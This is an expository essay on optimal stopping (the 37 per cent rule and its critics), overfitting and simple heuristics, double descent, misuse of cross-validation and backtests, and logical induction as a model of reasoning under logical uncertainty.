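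A searcher should start choosing 37 per cent of the way through her years of searching only if she meets people at a steady rate. F. Thomas Bruss proved in 1984 that someone who doesn't know how many candidates there will be can use time instead, but she has to start choosing when 37 per cent of the candidates can be expected to have arrived. Someone who meets most of her possible partners at university might reach that point at 20. The critical age also depends on when the search ends. Trick's would have been about 24 with a deadline of 35, and about 30 with a deadline of 50.

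### Strephon and Chloe

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2017), in *Lousy advice to the love-lorn*, attacked the dating advice with a story. Strephon lives in Arcadia, where there are 100 eligible women, and he plans to date 37 before he considers marrying anyone. The 17th, Chloe, is amazing, but he leaves her because there is an 83 per cent chance that someone he hasn't met is better. The 52nd, Phoebe, is better still, and he proposes. She refuses because she preferred Colin, the 15th man she dated. The 98th, Daphne, is nearly as wonderful as Chloe, and the chance that either of the last two women is better than Daphne is only about 6 per cent. But the rule requires Strephon to reject her too, because Chloe was slightly better and so Daphne can't be the best of the 100.

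Davis regards some of the false assumptions as fixable. People can sometimes go back to an option they passed up, though in a competitive housing market they often can't. They may not know how many options they will have, but they can sometimes estimate the number. Dating also takes time and effort, which the theorem ignores. Mathematicians have studied versions of the problem that allow for each of these complications.

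Davis thinks the "best or nothing" goal is much harder to defend. If Strephon had married Chloe, his marriage would have counted as a complete success or a complete failure depending on whether a woman he never met was better. He would never have found out which, and it would have made no difference to his happiness. Davis says he can't think of any choice for which this goal is reasonable. The goal is reasonable for Elton's bet, but it is hard to find other examples outside games and contests.

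The rule's best defence on this point is in a footnote to the article. Richard Cole observed that the rule finds the best option at least 1/*e* of the time, so its average result is worth at least 1/*e* of the best option, however the values are distributed, as long as none is negative. This gives some protection to a person who doesn't know how much the options differ. But a bad marriage can easily be worse than none, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

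The rule assumes that Strephon can only rank the women he dates, so he treats one who is slightly better than the other 16 exactly like one who is far better. But by the 17th date, he probably knows the usual range well enough to recognise someone exceptional. The version of the problem in which the distribution is known supports Davis here, because its solution has no period of automatic rejection.

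Finally, Phoebe is choosing too. If each person's preferences are independent of the other's, a woman who has rejected 37 men has only about a 1 in 38 chance of liking Strephon more than all of them. On average, he will meet fewer than two women in the second stage whom he likes more than all those in the first. His chance of marrying through his own proposals is therefore below 5 per cent, and most people in Arcadia stay single. If people tend to like those who like them, more of them will pair up, but if they all like the same few people, they will also have more rivals. Davis says the analysis would then be completely different and very difficult.

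The mistake is in the step from the theorem to the advice, not in the proof, so checking the mathematics won't reveal it. Taken literally, the advice also means that a 22-year-old in a happy relationship should end it and date other people for four more years.

### Whether "look before you choose" needs a theorem

Davis's criticism applies more to the newspaper articles than to Christian and Griffiths's book, which the articles resembled. He acknowledges that the book's first chapter and notes discuss the problem's variants thoroughly. Christian and Griffiths write that the answer "all depends on the assumptions you're willing to make about love", and they cover cases where a candidate can refuse, where the searcher can go back to someone they passed over, and where the distribution of candidates is known.

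The natural reply to Davis is that a reader can forget the number and still follow the advice to spend some time learning what is available before committing.

The lesson is sensible, but a much simpler argument also supports it. Hill considers someone who looks at half of the candidates and then takes the next one who beats them all. This strategy is sure to succeed if the second-best candidate is in the first half and the best is in the second, which happens about a quarter of the time. Picking at random from 100 candidates would succeed only 1 per cent of the time, so we can see without calculus that looking first is worthwhile. Overall, the half rule succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and the theorem's optimal rule raises that to 37.

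Christian had heard the lesson before he learned the theorem. When he was a first-year student unsure about his high-school girlfriend, a college counsellor told him to "gather data".

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, reached a similar conclusion without the secretary problem. He argued that people can't realistically examine every option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. *Rational life plans and the stopping problem* (2020) points out how close this is to the stopping rules. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the supply of options is unlimited and each inspection subtracts *c* from the payoff, the best policy is to satisfice by accepting the first option above 1 − √(2*c*). This formula gives the height of the standard, which Simon's description leaves open. If *c* is 0.02, for example, the standard is 0.8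 and the search takes five inspections on average.

The lesson also has limits. People need to look first because they don't know what to expect, so a manager making her fiftieth hire may have no reason to reject anyone automatically. *Algorithms to Live By* explains that someone with full information can choose without first looking. A reader who remembers only "look before you choose" could reject an outstanding applicant for no reason.

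### Do people stop too early?

Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport ran an influential experiment on the classic problem in 1997, giving people only the applicants' relative ranks. Bearden reports that participants tended to stop sooner than the optimal rule required. About a dozen studies have found the same, according to *Algorithms To Live By*. It looks as if learning the 37 per cent rule could correct this habit.

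Bearden wondered whether people stopped too early because the experiments paid only for choosing the best applicant, since people used to caring about quality might bring that goal into the laboratory. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006) tested this in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* by paying participants more for better applicants, rather than only for the best one. Participants still stopped too early, and they overestimated the quality of early applicants. That is a real error, because the best of three applicants may be unremarkable among 50.

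Whether the 37 per cent rule would help such people depends on what they want. If someone who skips the first 20 of 100 applicants skipped 37 instead, her chance of getting the very best would rise from 33 to 37 per cent, but her average result on Bearden's quality scale would fall from 0.88 to 0.80. If she cares about quality and sees only rankings, she already searches too long, and the rule would make her worse off.

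Search costs complicate the verdict further. Experimenters usually charge nothing for seeing another applicant, but sitting through dozens is boring, and participants may reasonably want to finish. *Algorithms to Live By* suggests that such costs could explain why people depart from the optimal rule. By the formula above, a participant who would give up a fifth of the prize to avoid sitting through the whole sequence should skip the first 29 per cent. However, researchers could make almost any early stop look rational by assuming a large enough cost, so they need to measure separately how much people dislike waiting. Search costs also can't explain why participants misjudge the early applicants. *Consumer Sequential Search* (Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues, 2003) charged a fixed fee for each further option and sometimes let people go back to earlier ones. Bearden counts it among the studies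 in which people searched too little.

Seale and Rapoport found no sign that their participants improved with practice. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues let people see actual values and got a very different result. In their online game, 6,537 players opened boxes of money one at a time and won only if they stopped at the largest amount. Each player had either seven or 15 boxes per game, and the amounts always came from the same distribution, which players could learn only by playing.

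At first, people stopped about a quarter of the time at amounts they should have rejected, and often passed up amounts they should have taken. By about the second game, they were winning as often as a perfect player who sees only rankings, around 40 per cent of the time. With more practice, they came within five to ten percentage points of the best possible rates for someone who knows the distribution, which are 62 per cent for seven boxes and 60 per cent for 15. The improvement was similar among people who played at least seven games, so weaker players giving up doesn't fully explain it.

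Nobody taught these players a stopping rule. They improved by learning what a large amount looked like, and after the first few games they opened slightly fewer boxes. They also had help that people seldom get outside a game, because after every round the screen showed what was in all the boxes, including those they had never opened.

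## Overfitting and the case for simple rules

People usually learn from far fewer cases than the players in the online stopping game saw, and some of the patterns they see are due to chance. A method that overfits to those chance patterns will describe old cases much better than it predicts new ones.

The psychologists Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) show how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher has data on 50 people and uses 20 weak predictors to estimate an outcome. A standard regression gives each predictor the weight that best fits the data, and on average it seems to account for 45 per cent of the variation between people. For new people, the same equation accounts for 2 per cent. Most of the apparent success comes from having so many weights to adjust, since 20 columns of random numbers would account for about 41 per cent (20/49) of the variation in a sample this size.

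Researchers in machine learning guard against this with held-out data, cases they set aside before fitting a model and use only to test it. Setting cases aside is wasteful when there are few of them, so many researchers use cross-validation instead. In the five-fold version, they divide the cases into five groups, fit the model to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. The average of the five results estimates how well the method will predict new cases, but only if they are the same kind as the original ones.

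### Why halving an estimate can improve it

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Curves that were allowed more bends matched the 30 days better. Predictions for other days improved only up to fourth-degree polynomials, which can turn three times, and got worse at higher degrees.

To see why, imagine drawing many samples of the same size and applying the same method to each. The method's bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, and its variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Then

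expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part of a new observation that no method could predict.

Suppose someone measures a quantity twice, and each measurement has an independent error with a variance of 4. The average of the two has no bias and an error variance of 2. If she halves that average, the variance falls to a quarter of what it was, or 0.5, but her estimate is now too small by half the true value. When the true value is 1, the squared bias is 0.25 and the total is 0.75. When the true value is 5, the squared bias is 6.25 and the total is 6.75. (Noise doesn't appear here because she is estimating the quantity itself. If she were predicting a third measurement, it would add 4 to every figure.)

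| Estimate | Error if the true value is 1 | Error if the true value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two measurements | 2 | 2 |
| Half the average | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Always zero, whatever the measurements | 1 | 25 |

Halving helps whenever the true value is within about 2.4 of zero. She doesn't know the true value, so halving is a bet that quantities of this kind are usually small. The bet gets worse as she collects more data, because the average becomes more reliable while the bias from halving stays the same. With a true value of 1, halving stops helping at 12 measurements.

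### One good reason

Psychologists used to explain rules of thumb as a compromise in which people accept less accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules are often more accurate as well, because a rule that ignores most of the information is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a top-division football team. If only one city does, she picks it and ignores the other cues. Otherwise, she moves on to the next cue. Under a second rule, tallying, she counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight.

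Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested both rules against regression in 1999, on 20 data sets that included house prices and school dropout rates. Regression fitted the old cases best, but on new ones take-the-best was right about 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. The margins are small, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression. In the city task, take-the-best later beat several machine-learning methods, including two that build decision trees.

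Simple rules sometimes outperform complex models in business too. Many retail managers assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't buy again, and in one comparison this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more complex statistical model.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules work better in some environments but not all. They built one artificial environment in which take-the-best did worse than a version of itself that accounted for overlap between the cues, and another in which it did better. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance. They expect simple rules to do best when observations are few and noisy, as they often are in ordinary life.

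The contests alone do not show that people should use such rules. A computer identified the most reliable cue by counting how often each had been right in the training cases. A person choosing between two flats has to know or guess which cue to consider first, and take-the-best does little to correct for starting with the wrong one. The contests also compared formulas with each other, not people who had learned take-the-best with people who had not.

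### Equal shares

The best-known application to money is the 1/*N* rule, which divides savings equally among *N* investments. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to find the mix with the best balance of risk and return, but he used a version of the 1/*N* rule for his own retirement savings.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal shares with 14 models based on Markowitz's theory, using seven sets of market data. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares. Markowitz's method is optimal if the investor knows the average return of every investment and how they all move together, but she has to estimate these from past prices. With 25 investments, she has to estimate 350 numbers. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that she would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before the basic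 method could be expected to beat equal shares. With 50 investments, she would need about 500 years.

"None was consistently better" is a weaker result than "equal shares always win", and Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research is less clear-cut than the popular account. In the original study, equal shares came first on one measure of performance but only fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. They again found that no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset, but more strategies beat them on at least one. On data for American industries, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, compared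 with 0.22 for equal shares. On a set of 24 portfolios built from groups of stocks, Markowitz's method had a ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal shares.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give an exact condition for when equal weights are best. Equal weights make an average of several forecasts vary as little as possible around the truth if and only if each forecast's errors have the same total covariance with the errors of the whole set. This holds, for example, when all the forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other. The condition nearly held for predictions of the American stock market one month ahead, and a blend of equal and optimised weights did better than either alone. For predictions one or two years ahead, optimised weights did best.

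### Using everything, but cautiously

The blend's success suggests a different lesson from the contests. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue that simple rules win because they make a reasonable assumption about the world, and that ignoring information is never the best way to apply that assumption.

Parpart and colleagues built a version of regression that pulls all the weights towards zero, with a strength the researcher can set. With no pull, the model is close to ordinary regression. As the pull grows, the weights shrink and become more equal, and in the limit the model counts every cue the same, as tallying does. They tested the whole range of strengths on the 20 datasets from the original contests. In all 20, the model predicted new cases best with a moderate pull, whether it had learned from 10 comparisons or 115. A second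 model, which ranged from regression to take-the-best, gave the same result.

The measurements in the earlier table follow this pattern. When the true value is 1, always answering zero works better than answering with the average of the two measurements, and answering with half the average works better than either.

Take-the-best also loses its advantage with more training data. In Parpart and colleagues' analysis of house prices, it beat regression after 20 training comparisons between houses but lost after 100. That test may have favored regression because it held out pairs of houses rather than individual houses. With 22 houses and 100 training pairs, each house had appeared in about nine comparisons before the test. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a reanalysis of the city task in which take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size.

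Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument in principle, since a method that can weight information sensibly has no reason to throw any away. But someone has to decide how strongly the prior should pull on the weights, and a person with only a handful of cases may get that wrong too. If she can't calculate weights in her head, counting the reasons on each side may still be the best method she can use.

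### Very large models

Modern neural networks can predict well on new data even when they have enough parameters to match every training case exactly. Textbooks used to teach that such a model should predict very badly, because error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as a model gains adjustable parameters. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. These networks could therefore have memorised all their training data, yet when trained on the correct labels they recognised new pictures well.

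Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the full pattern "double descent" in 2019. As a model gets larger, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found the same pattern in several kinds of deep network.

A simple case shows what happens at the peak. For a regression with 100 training cases and independent predictors that follow bell curves, statisticians can calculate the variance exactly. With *p* predictors, it is *p*/(99 − *p*) times the noise variance when *p* is below 99. Beyond 100 predictors, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. If the method always picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, the variance is 100/(*p* − 101) times the noise variance when *p* is above 101.

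| Predictors | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ÷ noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With about 100 predictors, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights are usually huge because they have to match every random quirk in the data. With 1,000, the method can spread each quirk over many predictors, where it does little harm to new predictions. But this also shrinks the real pattern. In this example, the method recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight, so the larger model isn't necessarily better overall. It does better when small weights describe the real pattern well.

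Double descent refutes the assumption that variance must keep growing with the number of parameters, but error still divides into bias, variance and noise. Training can steer a huge network strongly toward smooth, simple answers, and the network then resembles Parpart and colleagues' cautious middle way more than a wildly bending curve.

Most popular advice on overfitting doesn't yet reflect double descent. *Algorithms to Live By*, which has a chapter on overfitting subtitled "When to Think Less", came out three years before double descent had a name, and it teaches the U-shaped curve. Its advice is still sound for many personal decisions, because people have few cases and no training procedure that reliably steers them towards the smoothest explanation. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) also supports it, concluding that complex trading strategies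 overfit more and need longer records to test, though it studies linear models that treat their estimates as exact. But the general claim that a complicated explanation will predict worse than a simple one no longer holds.

### Psychologists and held-out data

Yarkoni and Westfall urged fellow psychologists to adopt methods from machine learning, including larger samples, cross-validation and models that shrink their estimates. This is probably the clearest case of people taking the idea of overfitting from AI and applying it to their own reasoning.

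Yarkoni and Westfall's most original point is that researchers overfit even when their models are simple. A psychologist who tries several ways of analysing her data and reports the one that works is fitting her procedure to chance features of the sample. This is called p-hacking, after the *p* value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In one survey they cite, 56 per cent of psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking their results, and 46 per cent admitted reporting only the studies that worked.

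Honest testing tends to produce less exciting results. One careful study of 692 adolescents used brain scans, genes and behaviour at 14 to predict which of them would be binge drinkers at 16. Its predictions were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for guessing. Yarkoni and Westfall point out that a doctor could have done almost as well by asking the 14-year-olds whether they smoked.

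In the same example, smoking may be an excellent sign of later drinking, but stopping a teenager from smoking might not stop her from drinking. In the LessWrong discussion *choosing prediction over explanation in psychology lessons*, a commenter objects that Yarkoni and Westfall blur the difference between prediction and causation, and that people who want to change something need to know what causes it. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, adds that the models that predict best are often biased on purpose, so they will mislead researchers who read them as descriptions of how the mind works.

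*One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. In every branch of psychology, the typical study now reports markedly stronger *p* values, with fewer of the borderline results that p-hacking tends to produce. The trend is encouraging, but it can't show what the idea of overfitting contributed, because psychologists also started collecting larger samples and registering their plans in advance during those years, mostly for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

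The evidence on cross-validation itself is more discouraging. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues) examined 210 studies, published in leading journals between 2020 and 2025, that used cross-validation to decide which of two models predicts better. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so the ten results are far from independent. Yet 204 of the studies used tests that assume independence. In simulations, such tests found a difference where none existed 19 per cent of the time on average, instead of the intended 5 per cent. If researchers repeat the procedure many times, as textbooks often recommend for stability, this false-positive rate climbs towards 100 per cent.

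Only these 210 studies described a relevant test clearly enough to judge. Zeng and colleagues started with 1,875, more than half of which did not clearly report any test or margin of error. They found no improvement over the five years and admit they made the same mistake in their own earlier work.

Sometimes a model is trained on information from the data held out to test it, a fault called leakage. *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, cites a review of 24 papers on predicting premature birth, 21 of which had this problem. Premature births are rare, so researchers often balance the data by adding copies or close imitations of those cases. If they do this before separating the training and test cases, the model is tested on near-duplicates of its training cases. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, a review of work up to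 September 2025 on estimating the severity of depression, found that only five of 66 papers met minimal standards such as saying clearly how they had divided the data.

So researchers have widely adopted the practice of testing on separate data, but many miss the reason for it. They treat overlapping tests as independent evidence or let the test answers leak into training.

### Trading strategies that worked in the past

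Investors have a strong incentive to avoid overfitting. They often judge a trading strategy by a backtest, which calculates how much it would have earned at past prices. Anyone who tests enough strategies will find one with excellent backtest results.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compared backtests with later performance for 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data but has no stake in the strategies. Risk-adjusted yearly returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points once real trading began. The gap for investors is probably larger, since the figures leave out trading costs and strategies the institutions rejected before launch.

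Overfitting is only part of the explanation. When Liu compared each strategy with others of the same type, a good backtest barely predicted how it would do against them. The backtests mostly reflected the recent success of that type of strategy. Strategies launched after the best periods for their type later fell by over four percentage points more than those launched after the worst. A bank that sells whatever has just done well will disappoint customers through regression to the mean, even if nobody has tuned the rules.

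The part that does come from searching can be corrected for. If someone tests many worthless strategies, the measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero, and the best will look good by luck. On average, the best of ten will be about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.3. The Sharpe ratio required of a strategy should therefore rise with the number of alternatives its inventor tried. A single hypothesis fixed in advance needs almost no correction.

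In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied this correction to strategies devised by language models, using software that counted every attempt. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 proposed up to 100 strategies in a search. None passed the full set of tests, but holding a broad range of investments did. Stronger models might find something better, though they would need the same correction. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had an impossibly good Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test, because counting attempts does not detect leakage.

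Even an honest investor may need many years to find out whether a strategy works. A strategy with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of *S* needs about (2/*S*)² years of new data before its average return is two standard errors above zero. That is 16 years for a ratio of 0.5 and 44 years for 0.3.

### "You are overfitting to one bad relationship"

Few people have that much data about their own lives. Suppose a woman leaves a musician who lied to her about money, and decides never to date a musician again. A friend tells her she is overfitting to one bad relationship.

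The friend has a point. If ten traits describe the man, she could blame any of 1,023 combinations of one or more traits, and every one fits the facts perfectly. A happy relationship with someone who shared five of those traits would rule out only the 31 combinations made up entirely of shared traits. She can't choose among the other 992 based on that experience, so she must be relying on something else, such as what she knows about people in general or which trait annoyed her most.

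Her three years with one musician taught her very little about other musicians, even though she learned a lot about him. Those years aren't independent pieces of evidence because they overlap, like the training sets in cross-validation.

The accusation is weaker if she decides to avoid people who hide their debts. This rule comes from the same relationship, but she already had good reasons to believe it, and one case is enough to remind her of them. It also matters how bad each kind of mistake would be. Squared error penalises being too trusting and being too wary equally, but if the man had been violent, she might judge another such relationship 50 times as bad as missing a good one. It would then make sense to avoid anyone with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being violent, even though most of the people she rejected would have been harmless.

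Finding held-out data for a rule like this is hard. She already knows how her earlier relationships ended and may have shaped the rule to fit them. Fitting old facts is some evidence for an explanation, but it is an easier test than predicting new ones. Friends' relationships that she hadn't considered are better, if her friends meet similar people. The best test is a prediction she writes down in advance, for example that a new partner who is vague about money in the first month will turn out by the sixth to have lied about it. She can't test "never date a musician" this way while she follows it.

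People can also use the word "overfitting" to dismiss evidence without examining it. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that psychologists have used a single label, "representativeness", to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of successful shots to continue. "Overfitting" is just as flexible in conversation. A manager could accuse an engineer of overfitting for wanting to ground an aircraft after finding one cracked part, even though a single crack in a part that should never crack is strong evidence.

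To support the charge of overfitting, the friend should be able to name the coincidence the woman has mistaken for a pattern, and a future case where their predictions would differ. The friend could also consider whether she would have objected if the woman had decided to date only musicians after one happy relationship with a musician.

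## Logical induction and ideal reasoners

The woman who swore off musicians can test her rule only by waiting for new cases. Other doubts can be resolved without new cases. Anyone with a pencil and some patience can work out whether 496,829 is prime, but they can reasonably be unsure until they have done so.

Her probabilities can also change as she works, even if she observes nothing new about the world. About 7.7 per cent of six-digit numbers are prime, so that is a sensible starting probability. Her number, 496,829, ends in 9. Every six-digit prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and only 40 per cent of six-digit numbers do, so the probability rises to 19 per cent. The digits add up to 38, so 3 does not divide the number, and the probability rises to 29 per cent. Once she has checked that 7 does not divide it either, the probability is about a third. If she keeps dividing, she will eventually find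 that the number is 691 × 719, and the probability will fall to zero.

Standard probability theory does not allow for these steps. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic imply that 496,829 is not prime, so someone certain of those rules should have been certain that it is not prime before she started calculating.

The usual defence of probability theory has the same impossible requirement. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the early twentieth century that someone whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she is sure to lose. But she can also be sure to lose to a bookmaker who knows more arithmetic. When she gives the number a one in three chance of being prime, she would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is, and someone who had already found the factors could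 sell her tickets at a guaranteed profit. Only a reasoner who knew every mathematical fact would be safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a good reasoner be safe in the long run from bookmakers with limited computing time.

### A market in mathematical statements

The logical induction framework treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 40 per cent will buy or sell the share for 40 cents. The traders are computer programs that place orders each day based on the prices so far. Each program must be efficient in the usual computer science sense, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Meanwhile, a slow source of proofs, such as a database of computer-checked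 results, adds new theorems.

Suppose the reasoner prices "A or B" at 20 cents and B at 40 cents. These prices are inconsistent, since "A or B" is true whenever B is. A trader can buy a share in "A or B" for 20 cents and sell a share in B for 40 cents, promising to pay a dollar if B is true. The trader is sure to make at least 20 cents, because if it has to pay out on B, its share in "A or B" also pays a dollar.

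| What is true | Cash in hand | "A or B" share pays | Trader owes on B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (with or without A) | $0.20 | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| A only | $0.20 | $1 | $0 | $1.20 |
| Neither | $0.20 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |

A program can make this profit without any information about A or B. It only has to compare two prices.

Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them, that is, gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. To measure gains and losses, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way of assigning true or false to statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and with the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This method lets statements that can never be proved or disproved have probabilities, and it keeps the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to one. *Betting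 on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect how likely statements are to be proved rather than how likely they are to be true.

A trader's orders must also vary smoothly with the prices. For instance, a trader might trade a number of shares equal to the gap, in dollars, between the price of B and the price of "A or B". With a 20-cent gap, it trades a fifth of a share and makes at least 0.2 × 0.2 dollars, or 4 cents. Over time it makes at least the sum of the squared gaps. Since no trader may gain without limit, the gap has to shrink towards zero, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. If a 20-cent gap lasted a million days and then closed, this trader would make at least $40,000, and the prices could still satisfy the criterion.

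The smoothness rule deals with a paradox. Consider a statement that is true if, and only if, its own price is below 50 cents. Everyone should buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, but if their orders change smoothly, there is some price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. To set its prices each day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then searches for prices at which that trader has nothing to buy or sell.

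### A distant digit of pi

In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. Someone who has no way to compute the digit should think there is about a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. With enough thought, she could rightly move to nearly 0 or nearly 100 per cent.

A market arrives at the same 10 per cent if it faces enough such questions. Suppose that on day *n* the reasoner must price the statement that digit number 10<sup>*n*</sup> is a 7, so that by day 100 it is pricing a statement about digit number 10<sup>100</sup>. (Digit number *n* would be too easy, because an efficient trader has time to compute it.) If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share in every statement. As long as a tenth of these digits are 7s, it would make about $200 on 10,000 shares, and luck would seldom change that by more than $60. At 12 cents,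 it could make as much by selling. The trader would have to keep its first bets small in case of an unlucky start, but in the end only a price of 10 cents would leave it nothing to gain. If an efficient program could predict the digits, it would profit until the prices matched its predictions.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. In the limit, its probabilities obey all the ordinary laws, and a claim has probability 1 only if it can be proved. The algorithm also treats its later probabilities as more accurate than its present ones. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, for large enough *n* the *n*th theorem costs nearly a dollar by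 day *n*, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this outpacing deduction in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

The other five properties are missing or doubtful. Ideally, a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true general law would approach certainty about it, but no computable method can do this and also be fully consistent in the limit. The algorithm also wastes computation and has no way to choose which questions to spend it on.

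*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, and a single rule against exploitation does have remarkably many consequences. But the guarantees all share the weakness of the 20-cent gap. They describe what happens eventually, with no useful bound on when, so they don't cover a decision with a deadline.

### Demski's lessons for people

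In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Abram Demski asked what the theory implies for human reasoning. He worked on logical uncertainty at MIRI, and the essay grew out of a workshop that CFAR ran for the two organisations.

One of his lessons is that beliefs may rightly change through thought alone, as they did with 496,829. His example is the Catalan numbers, which count, among other things, the ways to arrange pairs of brackets so that each one closes properly. The sequence is exactly defined, so in principle nothing about it is in doubt, but mathematicians still study it much as scientists study data, by looking for patterns and guessing at formulas. Ten pairs of brackets have 16,796 arrangements to list, but a formula gives the total in a minute. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would not need the formula, but a trader in the market makes money by getting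 right answers sooner.

A person should not be able to predict which way further thought will move her beliefs on average. Before the woman with the pencil looked at the last digit, she had a 40 per cent chance of moving to 19 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of moving to zero. Weighted by their chances, those average to the 7.7 per cent she started with. A logical inductor has a similar property, and people can use the rule too. If someone expects a weekend's thought to make her surer of a plan, she should either be surer of it now or suspect that she will spend the weekend collecting reasons in its favour.

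These lessons were available before the theorem. I. J. Good noticed the conflict with probability theory in 1950, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule about trusting one's future beliefs in 1984. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that the law about implications should bind a reasoner only after she has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that his proposal leaves open what her probabilities should be before the proof. Their new contribution is an answer to that question, but no person can carry it out.

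A second lesson is that a theory need not make predictions about most questions. In the standard Bayesian picture, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, but plate tectonics, for example, has no bearing on the price of bread. A trader can likewise bet only on questions about earthquakes. It earns nothing on the questions it skips, so it can't build a reputation without betting.

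Scientists have always worked with theories of limited scope. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also thought that a person need not have an exact probability for everything. If she gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8, the laws of probability require only that the probability of "A and B" be between 0.1 and 0.3, and she doesn't have to narrow it further. Jeffrey allowed gaps in a person's beliefs, whereas Demski allows gaps in the theories a person is comparing. The market adds a way to score such theories against each other.

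The last lesson is that credit belongs to those who move shared opinion in the right direction early. Suppose most people give an event a 20 per cent chance. One analyst persuades them to raise it to 60 per cent, a second then persuades them to raise it to 65, and the event happens. The second analyst's forecast was more accurate, but the first analyst cut the squared error of the shared opinion from 0.64 to 0.16, while the second cut it only from 0.16 to 0.12. If the event had not happened, the first analyst would also have caused most of the increase in error.

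Of the three, this is probably the most useful outside mathematics. Someone who admires a commentator for a correct call can ask how many others made the same call at the time. The idea doesn't depend on the theorem. John Langford and others had already designed learning methods around betting markets by 2012, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, and people had been trading in prediction markets for much longer.

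### Olivier or Gielgud?

Like thinking, an experience can change someone's mind without giving her an observation she can state. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes someone who is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. As soon as she hears the voice, she is 90 per cent sure it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but she couldn't say what it was. Most textbooks present Bayes' rule as a way to update on a statement that one now fully believes, and she has no such statement for what she heard.

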